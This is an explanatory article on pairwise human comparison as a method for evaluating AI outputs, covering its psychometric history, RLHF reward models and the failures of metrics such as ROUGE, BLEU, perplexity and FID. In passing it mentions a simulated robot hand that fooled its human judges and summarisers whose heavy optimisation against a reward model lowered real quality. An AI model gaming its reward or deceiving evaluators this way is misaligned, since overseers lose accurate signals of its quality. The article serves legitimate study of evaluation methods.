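# Pairwise Human Comparison as a Way to Evaluate AI Outputs

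## What a pairwise comparison is and where the method comes from

Pairwise human comparison is a way of evaluating AI outputs in which a person looks at two outputs for the same task and says which is better or, where the rules allow it, that they are tied. A single judgment provides little information, but thousands can be used to rank AI models or to train a model to write what people prefer. The usual alternative is a fixed metric, a formula set in advance that turns an output into a number. Psychologists used pairwise comparison in the 1920s to measure the quality of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes, and today's model rankings use closely related statistics.

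### One pair, evaluated twice

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, and they are going to cycle to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and has no idea what to bring. He begins his own summary with "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", and then asks what to bring and what to do. A human-written text like this, used as a standard for the model's version, is called a reference.

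Two models summarised the same post. One summary included "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago", a mention of the beach, and a question about what to bring and do. The other included "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", a request for tips, and the detail that the poster was a bit nervous and excited.

A simple fixed metric counts how many of the reference's words appear in each summary. Each summary contains 11 of the reference's 21 words, so both score 52%. Dividing by the length of the summary instead puts the first one ahead, 44% to 39%, only because it is three words shorter. Only the second summary contains the word "first", which is the whole reason the man is asking, but that match counts no more than the first summary's match for "with". "Nervous" doesn't count at all because the reference has "terrified", even though the man wrote "nervous" in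 his post.

The other way to evaluate the pair is to give somebody the post and both summaries and ask which summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues defined "better" for their judges as conveying the post more faithfully to a reader who has only the summary. They don't publish a verdict on this pair, and reasonable people could disagree about it. One person might think it a serious fault to leave out that this is a first date. Another might object to leaving out the girl from the festival, or to including "Thanks!". Nobody has to decide beforehand how many points to deduct for a missing fact. The instructions for the same task in *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on where human feedback is most needed in training, list six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, but include the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast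 rules" for trading one against another.

### Judges, ties and win rates

The AI model under evaluation is called the system, and the person who compares outputs is called the judge. A language model can also serve as an automated judge. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (2025), for instance, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model received a reference summary of a conversation and two competing summaries, in random order so that position could not sway the result, and had to answer "1, 2 or tie". Here the reference helped the judge decide, whereas in the word count it was the target. A reference can also be one of the two competitors, as when Stiennon and colleagues had judges choose between a model's summary and the one the poster had written.

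Designers of a pairwise comparison can choose whether to allow ties. Ties let judges report that they saw no difference worth noting, but also let them avoid hard decisions. The classical statistical models of paired comparison assume that every comparison has a winner.

Judges' choices over many tasks give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer one system's output to another's. In the Reddit experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), trained on human comparisons, won 61% of its comparisons with the posters' own summaries. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, won 43%. The preference margin is the distance from 50%, here 11 points above for the smaller model and 7 points below for the larger one. A win rate depends on the opponent, so the same models could have scored differently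 against a professional editor's summaries.

### Measuring, training and choosing

The same recorded choice can go into three different jobs, and it is easy to run them together.

The win rates above measure the system, and each summary is only a sample of what it can do. A judge who occasionally picks the wrong summary does little harm, because stray errors average out over many posts, but errors that always lean the same way shift the result.

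Training uses the choices as examples. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and used such data to build a reward model, a neural network that can give any summary a score. They adjusted it until it tended to score the preferred summary in each pair above the rejected one, then trained the summarising model to earn high scores from it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Flaws in the judgments matter more in training than in measurement, because the system changes in response to them. If the judges, or the reward model that imitates them, overvalue some feature, training produces more of it. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, while heavy training made people like them less even though the predicted preference stayed high.

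Choosing among outputs is the simplest of these uses. A writer who asks a model for two drafts and keeps the better one has made a pairwise comparison without changing the model. Best-of-N sampling does this on a larger scale by using a reward model to score a batch of candidates and keeping the top one. Comparison alone doesn't show whether the best output in a batch is any good.

Confusing these uses leads to practical mistakes. To train their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons among summaries from several sources, including the current model, an earlier version of it, reference summaries and various baselines. These comparisons are useful for training, but counting the wins in them is not a fair test of the latest model. A high score from the reward model is not a win rate either. The researchers had to collect new human judgments to find out whether people preferred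 the trained system.

### Thurstone and things without a unit

According to the mathematical psychologists Dzhafarov and Colonius, Ernst Weber was experimenting systematically with pairs of weights by 1846. A weight has a true value in grams, and much of the early research on perception was about how closely the sensation of heaviness follows that value. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which describes a method that needs no physical measurement. It applies to any attribute that a person can think of as "more" or "less", and his examples include handwriting specimens and children's drawings.

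Thurstone started from what looks like a nuisance: people are inconsistent. Show someone the same two specimens of handwriting on different days and the verdict may change. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, scattered around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen happens to impress more at that moment. When two specimens are far apart in quality, the better one wins almost every time. When they are close, their impressions overlap and the worse one often wins. The proportion of wins therefore indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version of the law, which assumes that every specimen's impressions scatter equally widely and independently,

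S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve below which lies the proportion of judgments that favoured specimen 1. The unit is the scatter of a single specimen's impressions. A specimen that wins half its comparisons with another sits level with it. One that wins 76% of them sits about one unit higher, and one that wins 92% about two. A specimen that wins every time has no definite position at all, since the formula would place it infinitely far away. The scale needs some inconsistency to work with.

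Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The law in its basic form describes one observer who judges the same pairs repeatedly and is not allowed to answer "equal". To apply it to a group, he had to assume that impressions vary across people much as they do within one person, which he thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later called the unit "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method contains checks on its own consistency. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C about 92% of the time. If it does not, the items do not fit on that scale.

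His best-known demonstration was *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He paired each of nineteen offences, from vagrancy and bootlegging to homicide, with every other, which made 171 pairs. According to *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, which describes a repetition of the study in 1998, the original judges were 266 students at the University of Chicago, who would have made about 45,000 judgments if everyone finished. Their choices were used to place the offences on a scale, including how much worse perjury is than smuggling, which no instrument measures.

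### Taste panels and chess players

Food scientists had a related problem because they could not trust their numerical scores. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, describes panels of tasters who scored samples on more or less arbitrary scales. Some tasters used the whole range and others only part of it, and two tasters with the same preferences could have quite different averages. He quotes two researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples would shrink when a better third sample was added. Choosing between two samples requires much less of a taster. Bradley accepted that this can lose information, because a ranking does not show the size of a difference that a taster might have been able to report. But he argued that when differences are slight, scores may seem more precise than they are.

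Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to analyse such choices in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score and calculates the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) notes that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the model first, in 1929, while working on chess. The model can place items on one scale even if some of them were never compared directly. Bradley illustrates this with a taste test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Two of the versions were never compared with each other, but both received a score through their results against the other two.

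Another of his examples shows that a single scale can hide disagreement between judges. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first diet won one of its ten comparisons with one judge and seven of ten with the other. Pooling the results gives 8 wins in 20, which makes the diets look much alike, even though the judges perceived differences in opposite directions.

Chess needed a rating scale that could be updated as players won and lost. In the 1950s, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo*, the official American system rated players by the quality of the competition at individual tournaments. ChessBase's *Arpad Emre Elo* (2003) reports that a player could lose every game at a tournament and still gain points. Elo, a physics professor and strong chess player, replaced it with a system that treats a player's performance as varying around a typical level,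 much as Thurstone had treated impressions of handwriting. The American federation adopted it in 1960 and the international federation, FIDE, in 1970. Elo warned against reading too much into the ratings, which he described in 1962 as "merely a comparison of performances".

### Exam scripts

In Britain, several boards set examinations in the same subject, and a given grade should be worth the same from each of them. One older way to check this was to ask experienced examiners whether a script lay above, at or below a grade boundary, but the result depended on how strict each examiner was. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains why the boards' researchers turned to comparing pairs of scripts in the 1990s. A harsh examiner and a lenient one may give the same two scripts very different marks and still agree about which is better, so their severity doesn't affect the result.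 Bramley acknowledges that the work is slow and tedious because examiners have to read the scripts, whereas Thurstone's judges could decide at a glance. He adds that examiners remember scripts they have already seen, although the statistics assume that comparisons are independent.

Researchers and schools have since used the method, under the name comparative judgement, to grade pieces of work. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes how assessors see two pieces of work and answer a very short question, such as which is the better writing, and a computer then fits the Bradley–Terry model to their decisions. The method relies on the assumption that people are more consistent when they compare than when they assign a mark. In one data set discussed in the paper, two separate groups of assessors judged the same 18 test answers, and their scores correlated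 at about 0.9.

A hundred essays form 4,950 possible pairs, but assessors need to see only a fraction of them. After analysing 101 data sets, Kinnear, Jones and Davies concluded in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) that ten comparisons for each piece of work are generally enough. They also recommended a stricter threshold than the usual one for calling a scale reliable. Some software chooses each new pair based on earlier results to save effort, but Jones and Davies advise against this because it can make the scores look more reliable than they are.

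They also say that comparing work in pairs is unlikely to help when the work can be scored objectively, as a spelling test or a multiple-choice paper can. Some AI outputs are like this. A program can check the answer to a sum, but there is no list of correct answers for checking a summary of a nervous young man's plans for the beach. Much of what people ask of AI falls between these two cases. When does a choice between two outputs give more information about their quality than a formula does, and when does it give less?

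## Why people can judge what they cannot specify

Comparing two outputs is most useful when people can recognize good work but can't write down what makes it good. OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

### The backflip

The robot, Hopper, is a flat figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and one foot, and it moves by turning the three joints between them. At first it moved at random. From time to time a person watched two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to a backflip. These choices trained a reward model, and the robot practised whatever the model scored highly. After the equivalent of about 70 hours of practice and about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

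The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to do the same job. At each step of the simulation, it scores the robot's movement as

backroll × (1 + 0.3 · height + 0.1 · vel_act + 0.05 · backslide)

The documentation for the simulated robot, Gymnasium's *Hopper*, lists the measurements behind these terms. Backroll is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards. The formula multiplies everything else by it, so a robot that isn't rotating scores zero, and one that rolls forwards normally scores below zero. Height is the torso's height in metres. The term vel_act is the turning force at each joint times that joint's speed, added up over the three joints. This is the power that the motors put into the movement, and it is negative when they act as brakes. Backslide is the speed at which the torso travels backwards.

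Rotation affects the score far more than the other factors do. If nothing else changes, raising Hopper's torso from its starting height of 1.25 metres to 2 metres increases the score by only about 16%, and drifting backwards at a metre per second adds less than 4%.

The formula leaves out several things that someone watching the clips might care about. It has no term for landing, on the foot or otherwise, and doesn't use the angle of the torso. It gives some credit for height but doesn't require the robot to leave the ground, so rolling backwards along the floor would also score. A robot that crashed after every flip would lose points only indirectly, because it would struggle to start the next one. The formula can even reward the wrong movement. If the motors brake hard enough against fast-moving joints, the part in brackets becomes negative, and rolling forwards earns a positive score.

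The hand-written reward function did produce a backflip, though OpenAI described it as "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from human comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the blog post, reports that the researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves. The same team judged the elegance of the results, with no outside viewers and no count of successful flips under each method. The case therefore illustrates the claim that people can judge what they cannot specify, but does not test it. It even counts against a stronger version of the claim. The paper says it was unclear how anyone would write a reward function by hand for behaviours like this one, but the blog post contains one that took two hours to write.

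### Recognising, demonstrating and specifying

A person can tell a machine what to do by specifying the task, demonstrating it, or judging the machine's attempts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. To specify the task, somebody would have to write a function of the robot's sensor readings that is high when the egg is good and low when it isn't. To demonstrate it, somebody would have to perform it in a way the robot could copy. This may be possible with a robot arm, but nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a body with one leg and no arms. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds that demonstrators need to know roughly the best way to do the task, and that a machine that learns from them typically doesn't become much better than they are. To judge the robot's attempts, somebody only has to recognise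 a good scrambled egg, which they can do even if they can't write the function or cook the egg themselves.

To compare two outputs, a judge only has to recognize the better one. Comparisons can therefore convey goals that a formula leaves out, such as landing upright, as long as the judge notices them and cares about them fairly consistently.

Comparing early attempts at a backflip is harder than recognising a backflip, though. In the early clips Hopper was flailing, and the judge had to decide which flailing was more like a backflip. Similarly, a reader who can recognise a great novel may not know which of two bad first chapters is closer to becoming one. OpenAI acknowledged that the method is only as good as the judge's sense of what looks correct, and the same post describes a robot hand that fooled its judges.

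People can state some goals in words but have difficulty translating them into quantities that a machine can compute. "Do a backflip" is a good specification for a gymnast. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes another such goal, in the racing game Enduro. The researchers used comparisons to train a system to drive alongside other cars, which players normally try to overtake. The game's own score leaves out this goal, but the instructions to judges express it in a sentence. Comparisons don't remove the need for a translation. Hopper's reward model is itself a formula, with two layers of 64 units, which the researchers fitted to the judge's choices because they couldn't write it directly.

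### Knowing more than one can tell

One explanation comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. Similarly, someone may see at once that a landing is clumsy without knowing which joint angles make it so.

A person who can't explain a preference may have a fine sense of quality or no settled standard at all. One way to find out is to ask the same question twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate two batches of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Both batches included the same human-written idea, which the researchers didn't know they would see again. Their overall scores for it, out of 10, had a reliability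 of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues could be confident that one person had really changed their mind only if that person's score moved by at least about 4.4 points.

However, the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable, which fits the idea that people apply steady priorities inconsistently. The researchers could also explain more of their judgment than Polanyi's phrase suggests. They stated in advance how much each of eight qualities mattered to them, and a score that combined these weights with their ratings of the idea strongly predicted their overall verdict. A formula could combine the ratings, but a person still had to judge how original or clear the idea was, and the reliability of the clarity ratings was only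 0.28. Because the researchers rated single ideas, we can't tell from this study whether they would have been more consistent when choosing between two.

### Criteria that form on sight

People may also be unable to state their criteria because they don't have them yet. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models as they set up automatic checks on a model's answers. The model had to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade its answers, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift.

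Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept answers in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some answers included "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and had to reconsider what a rule about hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

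Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle all the criteria before looking at outputs. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people who spent up to 40 minutes on a task that most of them hadn't chosen. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found something similar when 12 practitioners revised a model's scores for material such as patient records, essays and job applications. One practitioner wondered whether the criteria were "ever going to be exhaustive". The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

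*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people's criteria really change or whether people are just responding to the particular outputs in front of them. The proper-noun rule could be an example of either. The two participants may have realised that it was too strict, or the model's mistakes may have lowered their expectations. Comparisons don't protect against lowered expectations, because they record which output won and not the standard behind the choice. A judge comparing clips of Hopper could have a different idea of a backflip at the 800th choice than at the first.

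Criteria drift is also a weaker argument for comparisons than it may seem. Shankar's participants gave single answers a thumbs up or down instead of comparing them in pairs. The study supports looking at outputs before deciding how to evaluate them, and a person can do that and then write a formula. Some of Chopra's participants wanted this, including one who asked for a fixed rule that would stop any essay under 5,000 characters from scoring more than 5.

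### Is checking easier than producing?

A more ambitious explanation is that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed this for "many tasks" in their plan for training AI with human feedback. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's safety research, defends the idea more fully. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

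The essay also uses the example of peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them. Two committees can also agree on a decision and both be wrong.

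Complexity theory offers some support for the idea that judging is easier than producing, but only for problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. These problems roughly make up the class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them can't be solved quickly. Other work can be harder to check than to produce. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. In practice, a customer can reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for another. This works well enough if the programmer is honest, but a dishonest one can make a flawed program look obviously correct.

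There are also everyday cases where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions, such as whether a large number is prime. Anyone can answer "yes", but checking that answer means solving the problem. They argue that requiring an explanation restores the advantage, since explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a range of cases. A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds to propose but years to prove healthy or unhealthy.

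*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* uses nutritional supplements as a counterexample. A customer can try two brands and say which one felt better, but can't tell without laboratory equipment whether either contains what its label lists. Collecting thousands of such choices wouldn't help much.

Evidence from AI models is encouraging but limited. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own steps, with human experts' markings as the standard. On all but a few problems, the models checked a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly. But a model that approved every step without reading it would have equal shares, because it would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly. The result therefore shows that the models did better than blanket approval, not that checking is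 easy. People may also differ from models.

AI has also made producing something almost effortless in many cases. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief answer from a model can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer one on familiar material may be quick to assess. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes the resulting pressure at a company that wanted to double its output. The number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, with AI writing about 90% of them, but the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Approvals without comment roughly doubled. Developers also reversed more changes, but reversals grew more slowly than changes overall, so the lighter review may have done little damage. Even so, checking code can be much easier than writing it by hand and still take more time than reviewers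 have.

The backflip is an unusually favourable case because a clip of one or two seconds showed almost everything the judge cared about.

### When the formula is quicker

Some goals are easier to write down than to convey through comparisons. To test their method, Christiano and colleagues also used it on standard robot tasks that already had formulas. For one robot, Swimmer, judges were told that its centre "should move to the right as fast as possible", which a programmer can express in a line of code. The researchers instead collected 700 comparisons for each task, which would take one person between 35 minutes and an hour at the usual three to five seconds each. They acknowledged that a simpler approach would have been enough for these tasks alone.

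A formula can also include things that a judge cannot see. The standard versions of the robot tasks deduct points for using a lot of force at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because force isn't directly visible in a video. The handwritten backflip formula uses the same quantity in its vel_act term. With text, the equivalent may be visible but tedious to measure, such as word count. Several of Shankar's participants didn't trust their own grades on criteria that a program could check better.

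Formulas have become quicker to write, too. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a plain-English description of a task and had it write the scoring code. One task was Hopper's backflip, and the trained robot succeeded in all 100 attempts. As in 2017, the researchers watched the videos and decided what counted as success, assessing whether the robot flipped but not how elegantly it did so.

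They also asked for code that would make Ant, a four-legged robot, lie down. The instruction turned out to be ambiguous because it didn't specify which way up the robot should be. After watching the result, a person could explain that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and GPT-4 rewrote the formula.

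## How fixed metrics fail on open-ended output

The OpenAI researchers wrote a formula for the backflip, but people ask AI systems to write and draw too many different things for anyone to write a formula for each request. Researchers therefore rely on general-purpose metrics. For text, the most common ones count the words an output shares with a reference, as in the example of the first date at the beach.

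### Counting shared words

Researchers introduced BLEU for translations in 2002 and ROUGE for summaries in 2004. Both count runs of consecutive words. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's single words that appear in the output, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU works in the opposite direction. It takes the share of the output's words that appear in the reference (p₁), then does the same for runs of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄), and combines the results:

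BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few safe words.

Suppose the reference is "The doctor told the patient to stop taking the pills." One system produces a good paraphrase, "The physician advised the patient to come off her medication." Another writes "The doctor told the patient not to stop taking the pills", which reverses the instruction and could seriously harm the patient.

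| | Paraphrase | Reversed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference words found (ROUGE-1) | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reference word pairs found (ROUGE-2) | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.70 |

The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference, and BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one to four words, so a single zero makes the score zero. In practice, BLEU adds up the counts over a test set, so an exact zero is rare, but the dangerous sentence would still contribute far more matches than the paraphrase.

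The metrics credit only the reference's wording, and they give every word the same weight. These two faults caused this result and also affected the scores of the beach summaries. A second reference containing "physician" would help a little, but no set of references can include every good sentence. If the second system had written "firmly" instead of "not", its sentence would have been fine, but its scores would have been the same.

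References can also be worse than the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues found this in a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose references are probably the "highlights" from the news sites. Judges gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, but gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article. Adjusting for length removes most of the gap, lowering the opening sentences' score to 5.68. The researchers examined 20 cases where judges had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often one that readers would have known from the headline, and in 10 they included information that wasn't in the article. A system can earn a high ROUGE score on this collection by learning to make the same omissions and additions.

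### How often the metrics match people's judgments

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), Novikova, Dušek and colleagues compared 21 automatic metrics with people's ratings of computer-generated sentences about restaurants and hotels. Crowdworkers saw sentences from two systems side by side and scored each one from 1 to 6 for how informative, natural and well written it was. No metric consistently reached even a moderate correlation with the ratings of individual sentences. The highest positive correlation was 0.33 out of a possible 1, and it came from counting the words in a sentence.

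The metrics were better at detecting bad sentences. The word-based metrics had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with human ratings for sentences that people rated as uninformative, but 0.2 at most for average and good ones. However, low ratings made up no more than 7% of the total. Scores averaged over a whole system were also more reliable than scores for single sentences. Part of the mismatch between metrics and ratings arose because people agreed with each other only moderately, and no metric can match ratings that contradict each other.

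The systems in that study are long obsolete, but the pattern suggests that word-based metrics should become less useful as systems improve and produce fewer obviously bad outputs. The summaries of Reddit posts provide a test. Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries written by the same model and checked how often various measures picked the one a judge had preferred. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

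| Model that wrote both summaries | Another judge | Reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, trained to imitate | 69% | 71% | 58% | 54% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate | 71% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons | 60% | 62% | 50% | 56% |

The last row is for the best of the three models, where ROUGE did no better than chance and worse than simply choosing the longer summary. The summaries had also become harder for people to tell apart, since the agreement rate between judges fell from 71% to about 60% (with a standard error of 6 points). But the judges still shared some basis for their choices, and the reward model captured part of it.

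ROUGE also failed to reflect the improvement between models. People clearly preferred summaries from the models trained on human comparisons, but these models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the models trained by imitation. ROUGE did better when the researchers tested the same models on news articles, where the models trained on comparisons scored higher with both ROUGE and the judges.

### Optimising the metric

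A metric's errors may cancel out when researchers use it to compare two systems over thousands of outputs, but not when they select outputs for their high scores. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, choosing from up to 2,048 summaries of each post. When they chose by ROUGE score, human-judged quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they chose with a reward model.

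Perplexity, another common metric, is even easier to exploit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, averaged over its tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers normally calculate it on text that people wrote, where a low score means the model predicts real language well.

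This doesn't work well for diffusion language models, which start from a masked or scrambled passage and refine many positions at once. Calculating the exact probability that such a model would produce a given text is usually impractical. Researchers instead use generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of passages written by the diffusion model, calculated under a second, fixed model, typically the large version of GPT-2 from 2019.

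*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) describes a text generator that scores well on that metric without any training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text, in order of frequency, and repeats the list until it has produced 1,024 tokens. The output is identical every time and starts with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". Its generative perplexity was 19.6, where lower is better, compared with 19.3 and 20.7 for the two best diffusion models and 17.1 for human-written web text.

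Researchers knew that repetitive text can score well, so they usually also report word entropy, which is high when a passage uses many different tokens about equally often. The list had an entropy of 5.93, close to the maximum of 5.99 for 400 tokens and higher than the 5.48 of human-written text.

To see why the formula permits this, let P be human writing, G the generator and R the fixed model that does the scoring. Apart from a division by the length of the text, the logarithm of perplexity is the sum of two parts:

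- for human text, H(P) + D(P‖R)
- for generated text, H(G) + D(G‖R)

H is entropy, here the variety of the texts a source produces, and D measures how far the source's probabilities are from R's. In the ordinary test, H(P) is the same for every model, so a model can lower its score only by matching human writing more closely. In the reversed test, H(G) depends on the generator, so the generator can lower its score by producing less varied text.

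For example, suppose there are only three possible texts and R gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A generator that reproduces these proportions exactly has D = 0 and H = 1.5 bits, for a total of 1.5. A generator that always writes the first text has H = 0 and D = 1 bit, for a total of 1. It gets the better score even though it never produces the other two texts. A generator that only repeats the most probable text gets the best possible score. Word entropy doesn't reveal this repetition because it measures the mix of words within one passage and doesn't compare passages with each other.

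The formula doesn't penalize a generator for always producing the same text, and a list of common words probably scores well because it repeats. Language models are good at continuing a sequence that has already appeared. If GPT-2 predicted every repeated token perfectly, the whole passage would have a perplexity of 19.6 even if the first 400 tokens had a perplexity of about 2,000. Another of Franca and Tong's generators, which draws 512 common tokens at random and then copies them, fits this explanation. It scored 40.8, better than seven of the eleven diffusion models.

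Metrics that compare whole collections of texts expose these tricks. One of them, MAUVE, gave the list 0.004 on a scale where human text scores 1, while the diffusion models scored between 0.31 and 0.90. Pairwise comparisons mostly worked too. Three of four automated judges ranked all the untrained generators below every trained model. But comparisons, like generative perplexity, don't detect a lack of variety. A judge who sees one passage from each system can't tell whether a system always writes the same passage, so a generator with a single excellent paragraph could win repeatedly. Franca and Tong therefore recommend combining comparisons with measures of variety.

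### Pixels and pictures

Metrics for images have some of the same faults. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measures how closely an image matches an original, for instance after compression. It uses the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can have, and a higher PSNR is better. Suppose the original image consists of stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If a system reproduces the stripes but shifts them sideways by one pixel, hardly anyone would notice, but every pixel is wrong, so the MSE is 1 and the PSNR is 0 decibels. If the system produces a plain grey rectangle instead, every pixel is off by only 0.5, so the MSE is 0.25 and the rectangle scores higher, with a PSNR of about 6 decibels. Blurring a photograph has a similar but milder effect,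 because it changes each pixel only slightly while removing details that people notice.

Structural similarity (SSIM) was meant to improve on pixel error by comparing local patterns of brightness and contrast. As a training target, it was clearly better. In *Learning to Generate Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2015), people chose between two reconstructions of the same small image, one from a network trained to maximise SSIM and one from a network trained to minimise pixel error. They preferred the SSIM version for 86% of the images.

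SSIM looked much less impressive in a broader test by Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They showed people a small patch of an image and two altered versions, and asked which was closer to the original. People took about three seconds to choose, and agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Pixel error matched their choices 63.2% of the time, and SSIM 63.1%. PSNR would have made the same choices as pixel error, because it is pixel error on a different scale. SSIM was at a disadvantage because some of the alterations shifted or warped the image, which it wasn't designed to handle.

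The researchers got better results by running the patches through neural networks trained to recognise objects in photographs, then comparing the networks' internal measurements instead of the pixels. Three such networks matched people's choices between 67% and 69% of the time, though none had been trained to judge similarity. Adjusting the weights of these measurements to fit the human choices produced a metric called LPIPS, which is now commonly used alongside PSNR and SSIM. On images from real software, such as programs that sharpen video or add colour, the adjustment raised agreement with people's choices by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

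All of these metrics need an original, and there isn't one when someone asks for a new picture of a bedroom. Fréchet inception distance, or FID, avoids the problem by comparing a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, typically 50,000 of each. It runs every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and takes 2,048 numbers from inside the network. The distance between the two sets is

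FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of these numbers for each set, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the numbers vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better. Unlike generative perplexity, FID penalises a generator that produces the same picture every time, because its images don't vary as real ones do.

But FID depends heavily on the network. For *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected 207,000 judgments from more than 1,000 people on whether single images were real or fake. The fake images came from 41 generators trained on four datasets. On three of the four, diffusion models fooled people most often, but FID often ranked generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, ahead of them. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image affected FID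 most, and in portraits these were typically outside the face.

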